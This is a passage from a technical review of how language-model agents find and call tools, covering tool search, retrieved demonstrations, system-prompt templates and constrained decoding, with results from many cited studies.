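The effect of search on input depended heavily on the number of searches. Codex sessions with one search used 28% less input than those with the full list, while sessions with three searches used 32% more. On short lookups in catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search increased input by 22%.

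### When the search goes wrong

#### The model doesn't search

GPT-5.1 did poorly with search largely because it skipped searching. The Enkrypt gateway requires the model to look through servers and then tools, but GPT-5.1 often called tools by made-up names instead and completed only 23% of tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 87% with the same gateway.

A program can reject a call to a tool that hasn't been loaded and return an error, as Sadani and Kumar's program does. If the error message names the search function, the model has a way to recover.

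A model also has little reason to search when all the tools are already in the prompt, so adding a search function in that case achieves very little. One of Zheng and colleagues' gateways offered search alongside the full list of tools, and models used it in 31 of 5,400 runs.

#### The model searches with the wrong words

The built-in searches match words, so they have the same weakness as any retriever that relies on shared vocabulary. Arcade tested Anthropic's search on about 4,000 tools with 25 routine requests, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting. Regular-expression search returned the right tool for 14 requests, and BM25 did so for 16. Stacklok, which sells a competing product, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tool 34% of the time with Anthropic's search and 94% with Stacklok's own. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, and Arcade's 25 requests give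 a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, but a success rate near 60% on such ordinary requests is still concerning.

Models can make up for a simple search method by searching several times. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) required models to find their tools by keyword search in a set of 511. The three strongest models found 87 to 88% of the tools they needed, while a weaker one, GLM 4.6V, found 70%. Task completion depends on more than search, though. Two Claude models found nearly the same share of tools but differed by about 15 percentage points in the tasks they completed.

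A search with no matches returns an empty list and no error, so the model may act as if the tool it needs doesn't exist. Tool names should contain words the model is likely to search for. Anthropic gives the example of `search_slack_messages`, which matches more queries than `query_slack`.

The search log is the best place to find out what went wrong. *SING* (2026) separates cases where the queries leave out part of the task from cases where a sound query returns no suitable tool. Clearer group descriptions or an instruction to search for each part of the task may help in the first case. The second calls for better tool descriptions or a better search function.

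The search service can also fail. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a system at PayPal that normally combines embeddings with BM25. If the embedding service is down, the system uses BM25 alone, and if the index is missing, it gives the model every tool.

#### The model has no reason to suspect that the tool exists

In Partee and colleagues' Codex runs, the first search returned every tool the task required in 304 of 327 sessions. In the other 23 sessions, it missed 24 required calls. Ranking caused only one of those misses, and in most of the others the model hadn't searched for the tool.

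A model that searches for its own tools can miss prerequisites, just as a retriever can. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured this on 345 requests to a set of simulated everyday apps. One method, AnyTool, had a language model browse the apps and pick out functions. It found every function needed for only 30% of requests, although it took a median of 31 model calls and about five minutes on each. In 162 of the 241 failures, it found the function that the request named but missed those that supply its inputs, such as a login.

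Agents usually failed when they were missing a function they needed. In a separate check, Zhang gave an agent 16 functions chosen by a trained retriever. It succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the 16 included every required function, but on only two of the other 39. When given exactly the right functions, it succeeded on 26 of those 39, so difficulty alone does not explain the failures.

In both tests, the set of functions was fixed before the agent began work. With tool search, a model that gets an error about a missing login can look for the login function. But Li and colleagues found that on long chains of dependent cloud tools, a model searching step by step never found the complete set.

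Developers can make these prerequisite tools easier to find by mentioning them in the documentation of the tools that depend on them. The improved description of `set_max_price` in the home search, for example, names both `set_buy_or_rent` and `search`. A custom search function can also add the prerequisites to its results, as Li and colleagues' retriever did. Similarly, Anthropic's tools for controlling a computer load as a complete set when a search finds them.

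An index helps when a missing tool would be useful but the model could answer without it. Suppose the assistant has a tool for travel times and the user asks whether a flat is convenient for an office in San Francisco. A model that sees only a search function may answer from general knowledge, but a line about travel tools in the index would give it a reason to search for them.

### When to load everything

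Anthropic recommends ordinary loading for catalogues of fewer than ten tools, for very short definitions, and when every request uses all the tools. OpenAI gives similar advice for small sets and for functions that most tasks need. The results on short lookups suggest that ten tools is a low threshold for switching to search, at least on cost.

Vendors differ on whether to combine loaded tools with deferred ones, which the model must search for. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and deferring the rest. OpenAI generally advises against mixing them in its Agents API, although its other main interface allows both kinds in one namespace. A developer can test both arrangements on the same requests, counting completed tasks as well as tokens.

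Some agents make the choice automatically. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found that Codex defers MCP tools by default. Another agent, Hermes, switches to search when documentation for its MCP and plug-in tools would fill more than 10% of the context window. This rule saves space in the window but can be expensive. With a million-token window, Hermes would load all 55,000 tokens of documentation in the worked example, at three times the input cost of searching.

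Built-in search also isn't available for every model. OpenAI's requires GPT-5.4 or later in its Responses API, and Anthropic's doesn't work with Claude Opus 4.1 or earlier. A developer can still give an older or smaller model a custom search function, but GPT-5.1's results suggest that a retriever, or the full tool list if it fits, is usually safer.

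## Choosing demonstrations and showing the relevant ones

Some errors come from conventions missing from the documentation, such as the date format a tool expects. A demonstration can show these conventions in use.

### What an example adds to a schema

Anthropic illustrates the gap with `create_ticket`, a function that files a support ticket. The schema requires only a title but also accepts a priority, labels, a due date, details of the person reporting the problem, and an escalation record for urgent cases. It gives each field's name and type, but the model has to guess how to write the date, what a user ID looks like and which tickets need escalation.

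Anthropic lets developers attach sample calls to a tool's definition, in a field named `input_examples`. It gives three for this tool. All have a title, and the third has nothing else:

| Field | Login page fails | Request for a dark mode | Update to documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `priority` | critical | left out | left out |
| `labels` | bug, authentication, production | feature-request, ui | left out |
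| `reporter` | USR-12345, with name, email and phone | USR-67890, with name | left out |
| `due_date` | 2024-11-06 | left out | left out |
| `escalation` | level 2, notify manager, 4 hours | left out | left out |

The samples show the date format, the "USR-" prefix and the hyphens in labels. They also show which fields go together. For example, a critical fault comes with contact details and an escalation record, while a routine chore needs only a title.

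A developer could put the date and ID formats in the schema, which can require text to match a pattern. Rules about which fields go together are harder to express there, and the three examples leave them partly unclear because none shows a ticket of high but not critical priority. A sentence such as "Escalate critical tickets only" states which tickets to escalate, and the sample call shows how to escalate them.

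In an internal test, Anthropic found that examples of this kind raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. It didn't publish the number of requests, and examples should help most with complex parameters. Anthropic expects little benefit for tools with one obvious parameter or for standard formats such as web addresses. That may be why Hasan and colleagues could remove the examples from ordinary MCP descriptions without a significant loss. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers, also ranks clear descriptions above examples.

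These samples contain only arguments, so they don't show what kind of request should lead to each call. A full demonstration shows this, and it can also show several calls in order or teach a model how to ask for a tool. In *MCP-Zero* (2025), the model had to describe the tool it wanted so that a program could find it, and one example of such a request improved the results slightly. The paper suggests that the example led the model to write `filesystem_read` instead of a vague phrase like "read the file".

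### How a demonstration retriever works

Sample calls belong to one tool and load with it. Full demonstrations can involve any combination of tools, and a large pool of them takes up too much of the prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore used a retriever for demonstrations as well as documentation:

1. A person writes a pool of demonstrations in which every function appears at least once.
2. When a request arrives, the retriever compares it with the requests in the pool and ranks the demonstrations by similarity.
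3. The program puts the top three into the prompt, between the documentation and the new request.

The rule in the first step keeps the pool small. With *n* functions, a person needs at most *n* demonstrations to cover them all, and fewer if each demonstration uses several. Covering every combination of criteria in the home search would take thousands. The method relies on the model to combine calls that appear in separate demonstrations.

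Suppose the pool for the home search contains these four demonstrations, and the new request is "I want to rent a place in Oakland with 3 bedrooms for at most $4,000 a month." The retriever counts shared words and ignores common ones such as "in" and "for".

| Request in the pool | Criteria set in its calls | Words shared with the new request |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment to rent in Austin for at most $2,500 a month | `set_max_price(2500)` | rent, most, month |
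| Home for sale in Seattle with 3 bedrooms and 2 bathrooms | `set_num_beds(3)`, `set_num_baths(2)` | 3, bedrooms |
| House to rent in Denver with at least 1,200 square feet | `set_min_square_feet(1200)` | rent |
| Home for sale in Boston for at least $500,000 | `set_min_price(500000)` | none |

The Austin, Seattle and Denver demonstrations go into the prompt. None of them combines a number of bedrooms with a maximum price, so the model has to take `set_num_beds` from Seattle and `set_max_price` from Austin. It also has to leave out Seattle's `set_num_baths(2)` and change Seattle's "buy" to "rent". All three demonstrations begin with the location and the choice of buying or renting and end with `search`, so the prompt shows the required order three times.

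A user's request should be easier to match with other requests than with tool descriptions, because people phrase requests in similar language. This advantage disappears if a developer writes the demonstrations in the language of the documentation. For example, "We can't go over four thousand a month" will match a similarly phrased demonstration more readily than one that reads "Set maximum price to 4000".

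#### The home-search test

Xu and colleagues tested the retriever on the home search task, where none of the 100 test requests needs the same combination of functions as any of the ten demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Documentation only | With three retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.6 | 97 |
| StarCoder | 7 | 82 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0 | 66 |
| CodeGen 16B | 0 | 52 |

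The largest reported gain for an open model is 79 points, but the detailed results for these three models show a maximum of 75, for StarCoder. The models weren't just copying whole answers, since no demonstration contained one. GPT-4 probably also learned some functions from the documentation alone, because three criteria appeared in no demonstration.

#### One ideal example

The researchers also estimated how much a perfect choice of example would help. For each request to the weather service, they picked by hand a demonstration that made the same call with different values. Success rates rose by up to 45 points over documentation alone, which shows how many errors came from filling in the arguments. The method can't be used in practice, because choosing the example requires already knowing the right call.

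This result is better read as a limit on what a single demonstration could do. Xu and colleagues treated it as a limit on demonstrations in general, but three retrieved demonstrations raised StarCoder's success rate on the same service from 32% to 91%. The weather pool was unusually favourable, though. It had two demonstrations for each of the nine kinds of request, so the retriever could often find one that used the right function.

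### Choosing examples for longer tasks

In a longer task, a demonstration may be the record of an entire run, with every call, its result and the model's reasoning in between. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested such demonstrations with GPT-4o in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*. They used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 functions, and drew the demonstrations from 141 practice tasks that GPT-4o had solved itself. The 168 test tasks came in groups of three variants, so the researchers could count the groups in which the model completed all three as well as the individual tasks it completed.

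| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks completed | Groups fully completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One, written by hand, the same every time | 50.6% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One from the pool, at random | 58.9% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The most similar one | 64.0% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| The two most similar | 63.7% | 44.6% | 12.6 |
| Two chosen as a set | 65.8% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

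Most of the gain came from having any example. A random run from the pool added nearly 24 points, more than the tidier example a person had written. Choosing a similar run added about five more points. A second similar run added nothing, probably because the two most similar examples often show the same thing.

Choosing the two as a set is meant to avoid that overlap. In simplified form, the score for a request *q* and a set of demonstrations *S* is

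```
coverage(q, S) = sum over words w in q of

    the highest similarity between w and any word in any demonstration in S
```

The program starts with the demonstration that scores highest on its own, then adds whichever one raises the total most. For the earlier request to find flats in Oakland and send the best ones to a flatmate, the two most similar demonstrations might both be home searches. Once the set contains one of them, the other adds little. A demonstration of sending a message adds more because it covers the rest of the request.

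With 168 tasks, each completion rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the set's two-point lead over the single most similar run could be due to chance. The difference in fully completed groups is larger, but it amounts to only five of the 56 groups.

Full runs are expensive demonstrations because the model rereads them at every step. Each additional run added roughly 100,000 tokens per task, and showing two runs instead of one raised the cost by 40%. Gupta and colleagues also tried short excerpts. After each step, the program searched the pool for a step with similar reasoning, showed it and the step that followed at the end of the prompt, and removed both after one use. This placement keeps the earlier part of the prompt unchanged, so the vendor's cache still works. The excerpts generally helped at almost no cost, but they did not help when the prompt already contained two well-chosen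 runs.

The benefit partly carried over to functions that no demonstration used. On a harder set of 417 tasks, which included new apps, GPT-4o completed 38.7% with two chosen runs and 33.6% with the fixed one. The demonstrations can't have taught the new apps' functions, so they must have helped with more general habits, such as looking up documentation before making a call.

### Learning a tool from examples alone

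Documentation is sometimes missing or out of date, while logs of past calls are plentiful. Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, tested whether a model could learn undocumented functions from such logs. For each function they sampled 5 to 35 successful uses, each with the task and the calls that came before it. They either gave these to the model directly or had a model write documentation from them, with or without the sample calls appended.

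The table gives o3-mini's success rates with five demonstrations per function. o3-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in text before it answers. WorkBench covers office tasks, τ-Bench covers customer service for a shop, and CRMArena covers work with customer records.

| Test | Demonstrations | Generated documentation | Generated documentation and sample calls | Original documentation |
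|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 41.5% | 28.9% | 32.6% | 24.2% |
| τ-Bench | 48.5% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 78.6% |
| CRMArena | 69.2% | 52.3% | 60.5% | 72.1% |

The original documentation worked much better than demonstrations on τ-Bench and slightly better on CRMArena. Demonstrations did better on WorkBench, but the researchers suspect this was because many test tasks followed the same patterns as the examples. The result is encouraging for a company whose requests are repetitive, but it is weaker evidence that a model can use the same functions for something new.

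#### The missing symbol

Much of the loss on τ-Bench came from a missing "#". Half of the 14 functions need an order number that begins with this symbol, but the generated documentation never mentioned it. When the symbol is missing, the server replies "Order not found", which suggests that the number is wrong rather than its format. Adding sample calls to the documentation raised o3-mini's success rate from 10.4% to 41.0%, probably because those calls contained order numbers in the correct form.

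In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues had the model practise on the tools and write guidelines from its mistakes. In some runs the guidelines wrongly told the model to remove the "#". Inserting the correct rule by hand raised the success rate from 10% to 49%. When a developer knows such a rule, writing it down is far more reliable than expecting the model to notice it in the examples.

#### More examples, worse results

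Increasing the demonstrations per function from five to 15 cut o3-mini's success rate on τ-Bench from 48.5% to 12.9%, and 25 demonstrations cut it to zero. The demonstrations had filled the context window, even after the researchers shortened each one. A larger window would prevent the failures caused by running out of space, but the demonstrations also misled the models when they fit.

On WorkBench, GPT-4o-mini's success rate with generated documentation fell from 32.4% with five demonstrations per function to 15.5% with 35. Some functions had optional parameters for a start and end time. Documentation generated from more demonstrations more often described these as required, presumably because the demonstrations repeatedly included values for them. It also told the model to include a time zone, which caused an error. When a prompt contained many sample calls to the same function, the model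 sometimes called that function repeatedly.

The pool also contained mistakes, because Patel and colleagues kept every call from any run that ended in the right result. If a run sent an email to an address that didn't exist, then looked up the correct address and sent it again, both emails would go into the pool as good examples. Anyone building demonstrations from logs should check each step as well as the outcome.

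### Whether reasoning models still gain from examples

Vendors now recommend examples more cautiously for models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's guide to function calling suggests adding examples to fix recurring failures but warns that they may hurt reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its 2025 models, advises trying a prompt without examples first. If the task needs a few, they should match the instructions closely, because discrepancies can lead to poor results.

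#### How many examples a description replaces

One possible reason is that reasoning helps a model make full use of a precise description, which leaves less for examples to add. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies this trade-off in a setting simple enough to calculate it. The task is to learn a formula with *d* unknown coefficients from noisy examples. A description supplies a guess at each coefficient with a typical error of *τ*, and its precision is *c* = 1/*τ*².

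A prediction from the description alone has an expected squared error of *d*/*c*. If nothing else is known about the task, a prediction from *t* examples has an expected squared error of *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1). The two are equal when

*t* = *c* + *d* + 1

With five coefficients and a typical error of 0.1, *c* is 100, so the description is worth about 106 examples. If one description in ten is about the wrong task, and nothing in the prompt reveals which, the same description is worth fewer than five examples. Examples restore much of its value by showing whether it applies. After 100 examples, it is worth another 83.5 examples.

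When they answered without reasoning, all the language models tested relied far too little on a very precise description. Most came close to the best possible predictor when reasoning was turned on. These were regression problems, not tool calls, but the results suggest that a reasoning model with accurate documentation needs few examples. They also suggest including one or two when the documentation may be out of date, so that the model can check the documentation against them.

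#### Tests on newer models

Examples still help recent models that answer with little or no reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three commercial models on puzzles about a hidden map of linked words, with reasoning off or set to low. The stronger models gained substantially from examples, and GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, got more than 80% right with 32 of them.

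Worked examples can make reasoning models less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (2025) put full solutions to similar problems into the prompts of several such models. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by about 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, were smaller, at 4% to 8% with three examples. These demonstrations were long chains of reasoning, which the models can produce for themselves, but a tool demonstration may contain a fact they can't work out by reasoning, such as that order numbers start with "#".

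*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to tool use, in which GPT-6 Astra operated a simulated two-armed robot by calling a function with target positions for its grippers. For each of 42 tasks, the researchers had one successful run by an expert system, which they looked up by the task's name, so there was no risk of retrieving the wrong one. They showed the model this run as 16 pictures or as a text log of about 16,000 characters, and told it to follow the order of the steps but not to copy the coordinates.

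| | No demonstration | Pictures | Text log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 100 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 |
| Objects dropped, in 42 runs | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Collisions between the arms, in 42 runs | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per run | $4.94 | $5.11 | $5.84 |

The demonstrations changed how the model worked but did not clearly change how often it succeeded. In one task, the robot has to turn over a tile and add it to a row, which a single arm can't do. The model never passed the tile between arms without a demonstration, but it copied the handover when given either kind. It did not copy the last step, in which the expert held the tile upright to push it into place, so it knocked the row over and scored zero both times.

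Much of the difficulty in this test is judging positions from pictures, which an example from another run can't do for the model. Examples are more likely to help with filling in a support ticket, because the model can reuse the demonstrated format directly. On current evidence, a developer with a reasoning model should start with documentation, then add examples for the requests that still fail because of a convention or a choice of fields. The developer can check whether the examples help by running the same test requests with and without them.

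### Number, order and variety

Anthropic suggests one to five sample calls per tool, with realistic values. At least one should fill in every field and at least one should include only the required fields, so that the model doesn't conclude that every field is necessary. That error occurred in Patel and colleagues' test, where the optional time parameters appeared so often that they seemed required.

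For full demonstrations, three retrieved examples were enough in the home search. In AppWorld, a second example helped mainly when it covered something the first did not. A larger pool of demonstrations can help with difficult tasks, even when the prompt holds only three at a time. In a simulated online shop, Xu and colleagues got better results with more than one demonstration per function, taking more than 1,500 from recordings of people shopping.

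Many of the recordings in that test were too long for the models of the time, so the researchers made a second pool from the 200 shortest and cut most of the products the shopper hadn't wanted. LLaMA 30B scored zero with the full recordings and 30.6 out of 100 with the shortened ones. Today's context windows would hold the full recordings, but trimming irrelevant results from a demonstration still saves tokens at every step.

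*DICE* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that changing the order of the examples can change the result. Models tend to give more weight to text near the end of the prompt, so putting the closest match last is a reasonable default. A developer can check how much the order matters by shuffling the examples and rerunning the test.

A prompt is also worth testing with a different set of examples. In Hsieh and colleagues' 2023 tests, the score with two demonstrations varied widely with the choice of examples. If swapping one good example for another greatly changes the success rate, the model is probably relying on the examples for something the documentation should state.

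### How demonstrations go wrong

**Copied values.** The model may carry "Seattle", "buy" or the two bathrooms over from a demonstration into a request for a flat in Oakland. This is most likely when every demonstration has the same value, such as "buy". Varying the values shows the model which parts of the call depend on the request. A program can also search the model's calls for values that appear in the demonstrations but not in the request or any tool result. For identifiers such as user numbers, it helps to use ones that the live system will reject, so that a copied one causes an error instead of changing somebody's record.

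Demonstrations teach little about a function that none of them uses, which is why documentation worked so much better in the test with 200 renamed commands. A program can list the functions and optional parameters that are missing from the pool of demonstrations. The developer can then write examples for the ones that matter and check that the documentation for the rest is good enough on its own.

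A retriever always returns its top three demonstrations, even if nothing in the pool resembles the request. Xu and colleagues' method has no minimum similarity score. Gupta and colleagues set one for their short excerpts and showed none when no past step was similar enough. The same rule works for full demonstrations if the model can manage without them. The cut-off needs testing, because in AppWorld even a randomly chosen run was far better than no demonstration.

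A model may follow an outdated demonstration over corrected documentation, so the pool needs checking whenever a tool changes. This is easy to automate by running every demonstration's calls against a test copy of the tool. This will catch renamed functions and rejected values, and comparing the results with stored ones will catch many calls that still run but now do something different.

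## Writing the system prompt and restricting the output

Even with good documentation and examples, a model may add conversational text that keeps its tool calls from running. In 2023 the usual remedy was an instruction in the system prompt. Vendors now handle much of this through training and the software that runs the model. The system prompt is now mostly needed to tell the model when to use tools, and models follow those instructions less reliably.

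### The 2023 template

Xu and colleagues used one template for all their tasks. For the home search, it would contain these parts in this order:

| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Role | An assistant that puts functions in the correct order and adds no new functions or unnecessary text | Discourages invented functions and chat |
| Functions | Documentation of the 15 functions | Supplies names and arguments |
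| Format | A task followed by an action, with an instruction to write only code | Makes the output something a program can run |
| Demonstrations | The three retrieved examples | Show the format and the calls in use |
| Goal | The user's request | |
| Cue | The word "Action:" | Makes a call the natural thing to write next |

A program filled in the functions, demonstrations and goal, so a person had to write the template only once. Xu and colleagues wrote the role in the first person ("my focus is on assembling the APIs"), which suits models without chat training. Such a model continues the document it is given, and the most natural continuation after "Action:" is a function call.

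### What the template did alone

The researchers also tested the template without demonstrations or fine-tuning. The table gives success rates in per cent, first with documentation only and then with the template added.

| Task | GPT-4 | StarCoder | LLaMA 30B | CodeGen 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 81.3 → 78.4 | 32 → 71 | 39 → 50 | 7 → 32 |
| Cat pictures | 97.4 → 94.2 | 71 → 91 | 49 → 88 | 78 → 69 |
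| Home search | 76.6 → 72.7 | 7 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Trip booking | 91.5 → 89.6 | 13.3 → 7.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Google Sheets | 5.7 → 28.6 | 5.9 → 15.9 | 0 → 11.4 | 1.4 → 7.1 |

The open models gained most on the weather and cat services, where each request needs one call. On home search and trip booking, where each request needs several, the template made no difference for LLaMA and CodeGen, and StarCoder got slightly worse. The role includes the phrase "the correct order" but doesn't specify it. Instructions about form can stop a model from chatting without giving it the facts it lacks about the tool.

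GPT-4's score fell by two to four points on each of the first four tasks. Each drop is small enough to be chance, and GPT-4 already made few errors in the form of its output on those tasks. On Google Sheets, its correct answers rose from about four in 70 to about 20. Many of its earlier failures there were probably correct answers surrounded by explanations or set-up code.

The template must also have fixed some errors that Xu and colleagues didn't count as errors of form. Only 23 of StarCoder's 100 weather answers couldn't run, yet it got 39 more right. CodeGen had no such answers and still got 25 more right. A weather call is one long web address, so a badly written address can count as a wrong function or a wrong argument. The instruction not to invent functions may also have helped.

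### Training and constrained decoding

Two later changes made the "write only code" instruction largely unnecessary. Vendors trained their models to write tool calls in a fixed structure, separate from ordinary text. They also added constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports how often models matched complicated schemas in OpenAI's own test. A 2023 version of GPT-4 did so less than 40% of the time. A GPT-4o model trained on such schemas reached 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

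Constrained decoding works like this:

1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid.
2. Before each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest.
4. The model's next token comes from those that remain.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for an allowed token *t*, the new probability is

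*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (sum of *p* over all allowed tokens)

Suppose the model has written `"mode": "` in a call to `set_buy_or_rent`, and gives "lease" a probability of 0.5, "rent" 0.4 and "buy" 0.1. The schema allows only "rent" and "buy", so constrained decoding removes "lease" and raises "rent" to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and "buy" to 0.2. "Rent" is still four times as likely as "buy", because constrained decoding removes invalid values but doesn't help the model choose among valid ones.

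Developers turn this on by setting `"strict": true` in the tool's definition. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the setting guarantees a valid tool name and arguments that match the schema. Without it, Claude might fill in a passenger count as "two" or "2" instead of the number 2. However, OpenAI notes that the output can still break the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches its length limit before finishing.

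Restricting output to JSON slows generation modestly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that the restriction reduced the tokens produced per second by about 5% to 21% in two open models with 8 billion weights.

### How often schema errors remain

Without the restriction, most current models still write valid JSON nearly every time. *ToolSpec* (2026) reports that programs can reliably parse the calls of current tool-use models. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 200 requests that needed several calls. Between 0% and 2% of their answers could not be parsed, and 7% to 10% had the right number of calls but a wrong name or value.

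Valid JSON can still violate a tool's schema, and this happens more with unfamiliar tools. In the linked puzzles of Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 left out a required parameter 8.7 times per puzzle on ten-part puzzles, and MiniMax-M2, an open model, did so 13.4 times on 20-part puzzles. Strict mode prevents these errors.

Changing a tool's interface can cause invalid calls. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), the test program rejected 66% of Qwen3 4B's calls after the researchers had merged its tools, typically because the model had called a tool by its original name. For a larger Qwen3 model, running such calls as the original action instead of rejecting them raised the success rate by 69 percentage points. The model had usually chosen a suitable action but written it in the wrong form. Merging `set_min_price` and `set_max_price` could cause the same problem, so a developer should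 rerun the test after merging tools.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gives an example from a calendar tool. The request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model's call included these arguments:

```json
{
  "tool": "create_calendar_event",
  "arguments": { "attendee": "Leo", "duration_minutes": 180 }
}
```

The duration is a whole number, as the schema requires, so the calendar would book three hours. A call can also be valid but incomplete. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes a model that wrote `PerPage` for `perPage`, which the restriction fixed. In another case the model left out an optional argument that it could have inferred from the request, and the restriction did not correct this because the call was still valid.

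Verma measured validity and correctness separately on requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, with 40 requests of each kind in each of five runs. The last column covers requests where the model should not have called any tool.

| Model | Valid without restriction | Correct without restriction | Correct with restriction | Rightly called nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 91.5% |
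| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 46.0% |

Restricting the output made another 15.5% of Qwen3 8B's calls valid, but only another 5.5% correct. It changed nothing for the other two models. Verma's records leave out the version of the scoring software and the exact requests, which makes the scores hard to compare with other results from the leaderboard, so the changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves.

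Restricting the output can also make a small model less accurate. In Ray's calendar test, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights wrote valid calls every time, with or without the restriction. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 91.5% of 200 calls were correct, but with the schema enforced, only 48% were. Of the 104 failures with the schema enforced, 102 had only the duration wrong, which looks more like a fault with that one field than a general loss of ability. On Ray's other tasks, enforcing a schema lowered the accuracy of two small models and raised that of a third.

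Ray suggests letting a small model work out the answer freely and converting it to the schema afterwards. The calendar test doesn't separately support this, because its version of the method only reformatted the calls from the unrestricted run. Developers can check whether they need this method by running the same requests with strict mode on and off and counting correct calls instead of valid ones.

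### When the restriction blocks the right response

Sometimes the right response is to call no tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a schema requiring one of ten tool names removes that option. The model might then call a weather tool to answer a legal question.

Adding "None" to the list of allowed tool names may not be enough to stop a model from calling a tool when none fits. Lee and colleagues included it when they restricted small models to valid names, but Qwen2.5 3B's score still fell from 83.6% to 60.9% on the part of MetaTool where no tool fits. The restriction helped these models avoid inventing tool names, but it also seems to have made them more likely to call a tool.

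Restricting the format of the final answer can instead stop a model from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes an assistant that had to look up information with tools and then report it in a fixed JSON format. When tools and format enforcement were both on, several open models stopped calling tools, because the software enforced the JSON format from the first token and so blocked the special text that opens a tool call. The models then returned well-formed reports without looking anything up.

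Their remedy was to run the model twice, first with tools and no output format, then with the format for the final report. Some vendors' interfaces already allow tools and an output format in one request, as Anthropic's *Structured outputs* does. With an open model, a developer should check the log for missing tool calls after turning on a format for the final answer.

### When the model ignores an instruction to use a tool

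A schema cannot determine whether a request needs a tool, so developers still write instructions about this. *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) tested one such instruction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 programming tasks. The tool listed every file linked to a given file. The prompt told the model to call the tool before editing anything, but in 51 of 88 runs (58%) the model never called it.

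Use depended heavily on the kind of task:

| How the needed files could be found | Runs that used the tool |
|---|---|
| By searching for words in the task | 6 of 27 |
| By following chains of links between files | 0 of 30 |
| Only through links, with no wording in common | 31 of 31 |

Skipping the tool was reasonable in the first group, where a plain word search found every file. It was a mistake in the third, where runs with the tool opened 99.4% of the needed files and runs without access to it opened 76.2%. The second group is the most worrying, because the tool was designed for those tasks and the model missed about a quarter of the needed files.

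The 31 runs in the last row used an improved prompt. With the first version, the model called the tool in 30 of 35 runs on those tasks. Paipuru then added a mandatory checklist and put it at the end of the prompt, because models tend to overlook text in the middle. The change from 30 of 35 to 31 of 31 is only borderline evidence, and it doesn't separate the checklist's effect from that of its position. All the tasks came from one small Python application, and the score counted files opened, not working code.

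### When instructions against overuse go too far

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied the opposite problem, unnecessary tool calls. They gave six open models 2,250 tasks, from easy ones such as 20 + 20 to hard ones such as arithmetic in the trillions, which the models could rarely do without a tool. With a neutral prompt, the models averaged between one and two calls per task and often called tools even on the easy tasks.

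The researchers then tried stricter wording. The table gives the average change from the neutral prompt across the six models.

| Method | Calls saved per task | Accuracy lost on easy tasks | Accuracy lost on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools "only if necessary" | 0.06 | 0.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Tools are expensive, so use them sparingly | 0.46 | 6.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Do not use any tools | 0.71 | 18.1 points | 41.4 points |
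| Classifier and opening sentence | 0.48 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

Telling a model to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Asking it to use them sparingly cut calls on both hard and easy tasks, and each call saved on a hard task lowered accuracy nearly three times as much as one saved on an easy task. Some calls continued even when the prompt banned them outright.

Telling the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool cut some needless calls by the Qwen models but still lowered accuracy on hard tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model described the call it was going to make but never made a valid one.

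The last row of the table shows a more selective method. Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a task needed a tool. A program then began the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and the model continued from there. This saved about as many calls as asking the model to use tools sparingly, and reduced overall accuracy by a fifth as much. The method requires access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't usually give.

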